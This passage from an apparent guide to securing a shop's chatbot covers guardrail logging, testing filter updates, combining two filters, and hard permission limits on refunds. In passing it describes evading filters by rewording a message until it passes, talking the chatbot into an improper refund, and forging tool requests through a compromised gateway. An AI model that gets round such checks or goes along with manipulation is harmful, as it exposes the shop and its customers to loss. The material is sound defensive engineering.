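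The shop needs logs to count verdicts and investigate mistakes, but a log of every message would be another store of private data to protect. Logs can also leak keys. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that its gateway could record API keys in plain text when a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of just its result. Administrators could see the keys in spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the monitoring system. Version 1.82.3 fixed the problem.

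Masking is a weak defence because it can leave part of a secret visible. Intruder, a security company, lists a 2024 flaw in which LiteLLM masked only the first five characters of each key. It is safer to record only fields from an approved list. Braintrust, which sells monitoring for AI applications, chose this method after its software recorded LiteLLM users' credentials, according to the company's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials*.

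For each check, the shop could log the time, a random request number, the filter's version, the threshold, the score, the category, the verdict and any error. It should leave out a guard model's written explanation, which may quote the customer. An ordinary hash of the message wouldn't keep it private, because someone could hash likely messages and look for a match.

Employees need some real text to find the guardrail's wrong verdicts. The shop can keep a small sample with personal data masked, store it separately from the logs, limit who can read it, and delete it after a fixed period.

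### Testing after each update

When the shop repeats its labelled test after an update, it should run the messages through both the old and new versions and compare the verdicts message by message, because totals can hide changes. If the old version caught 450 of 500 harmful messages and the new one catches 445, the new version may have started missing 25 messages and catching 20 others. The shop should read those 45 messages before deciding whether to adopt the new version.

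The shop should also test the code around the filter. It can send a message that is too long, return a verdict with no label, and disconnect the filter to confirm that the chatbot still fails closed.

Two of LiteLLM's incident reports show why ordinary tests aren't enough. LiteLLM says that in July an update disrupted the reuse of earlier prompts on one route to Anthropic's models. Replies were still correct, but affected teams' daily costs doubled or tripled. In August, a developer made a one-line change that passed records of failed requests through code for masking credentials, which made the records roughly double in size with every retry. As a result, one customer's gateway repeatedly ran out of memory in September. This happened only because a model provider kept failing while a separate data store was unreachable, so a test with every service working would not have caught the problem.

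After these tests, the shop can send a small share of live conversations to the new version and watch its costs, delays, errors and block rate. The shop should keep the old version ready to switch back to, unless the update fixed a security flaw.

### Combining two filters

Using two filters and blocking any message that either one flags can catch more harm. If each misses 10% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same messages. If both filters have the same miss rate *m*, the combined miss rate is

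*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one filter doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely, and 1 means that they always miss the same messages.

Adding a second filter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If each filter wrongly flags 2% of acceptable messages and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one filter flags an acceptable message is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. The table assumes the same correlation between filters for false positives and false negatives.

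| Correlation between errors | Harmful messages both filters miss | Acceptable messages at least one filter flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% |

A shop that runs two filters can estimate the correlation between their errors by testing both on the same 1,000 harmful messages. If each filter misses 100 and the errors are independent, about 10 messages should get past both. If 55 do, the correlation is 0.5. An attacker who keeps rewriting a message until it passes both filters can get through more often than these average rates.

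Filters that work differently are more likely to make different errors, so a guard model and a pattern check for API keys may complement each other better than two guard models. But each extra package brings dependencies and a release process that an attacker could compromise, so a second filter is worth adding only if it catches enough harmful messages that the first one misses.

### Limits on what the chatbot can do

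Limits on the chatbot's permissions can stop a harmful request even when the filters miss it. If someone persuades the shop's chatbot to request a refund on a six-month-old order and every filter passes the exchange, the order system can still check the delivery date and reject the refund because more than 30 days have passed. Repeated attempts with different wording also fail, because the wording doesn't change the delivery date.

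The shop can set several such limits:

- The order system identifies the customer from her login, so claiming another name in the chat has no effect.
- The chatbot's database account can read only that customer's orders.
- The refund tool accepts an order number and takes the amount from the order record.
- An employee approves refunds above $50, and the system stops automatic refunds after a daily total.

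A cap limits the loss when an attack works. In the earlier example, where each successful attack cost $500, the expected loss was at least 5 cents per use. A $50 cap would reduce that minimum to half a cent, even if the filter stayed the same.

These limits don't prevent a false promise or an insult, so the shop still needs to filter the chatbot's replies. They do help if the guardrail software is compromised. Obsidian Security demonstrated that an intruder who controls the gateway can forge the model's requests to use tools, so the order system should enforce the limits itself on every request, even one that appears to come from the shop's own chatbot.
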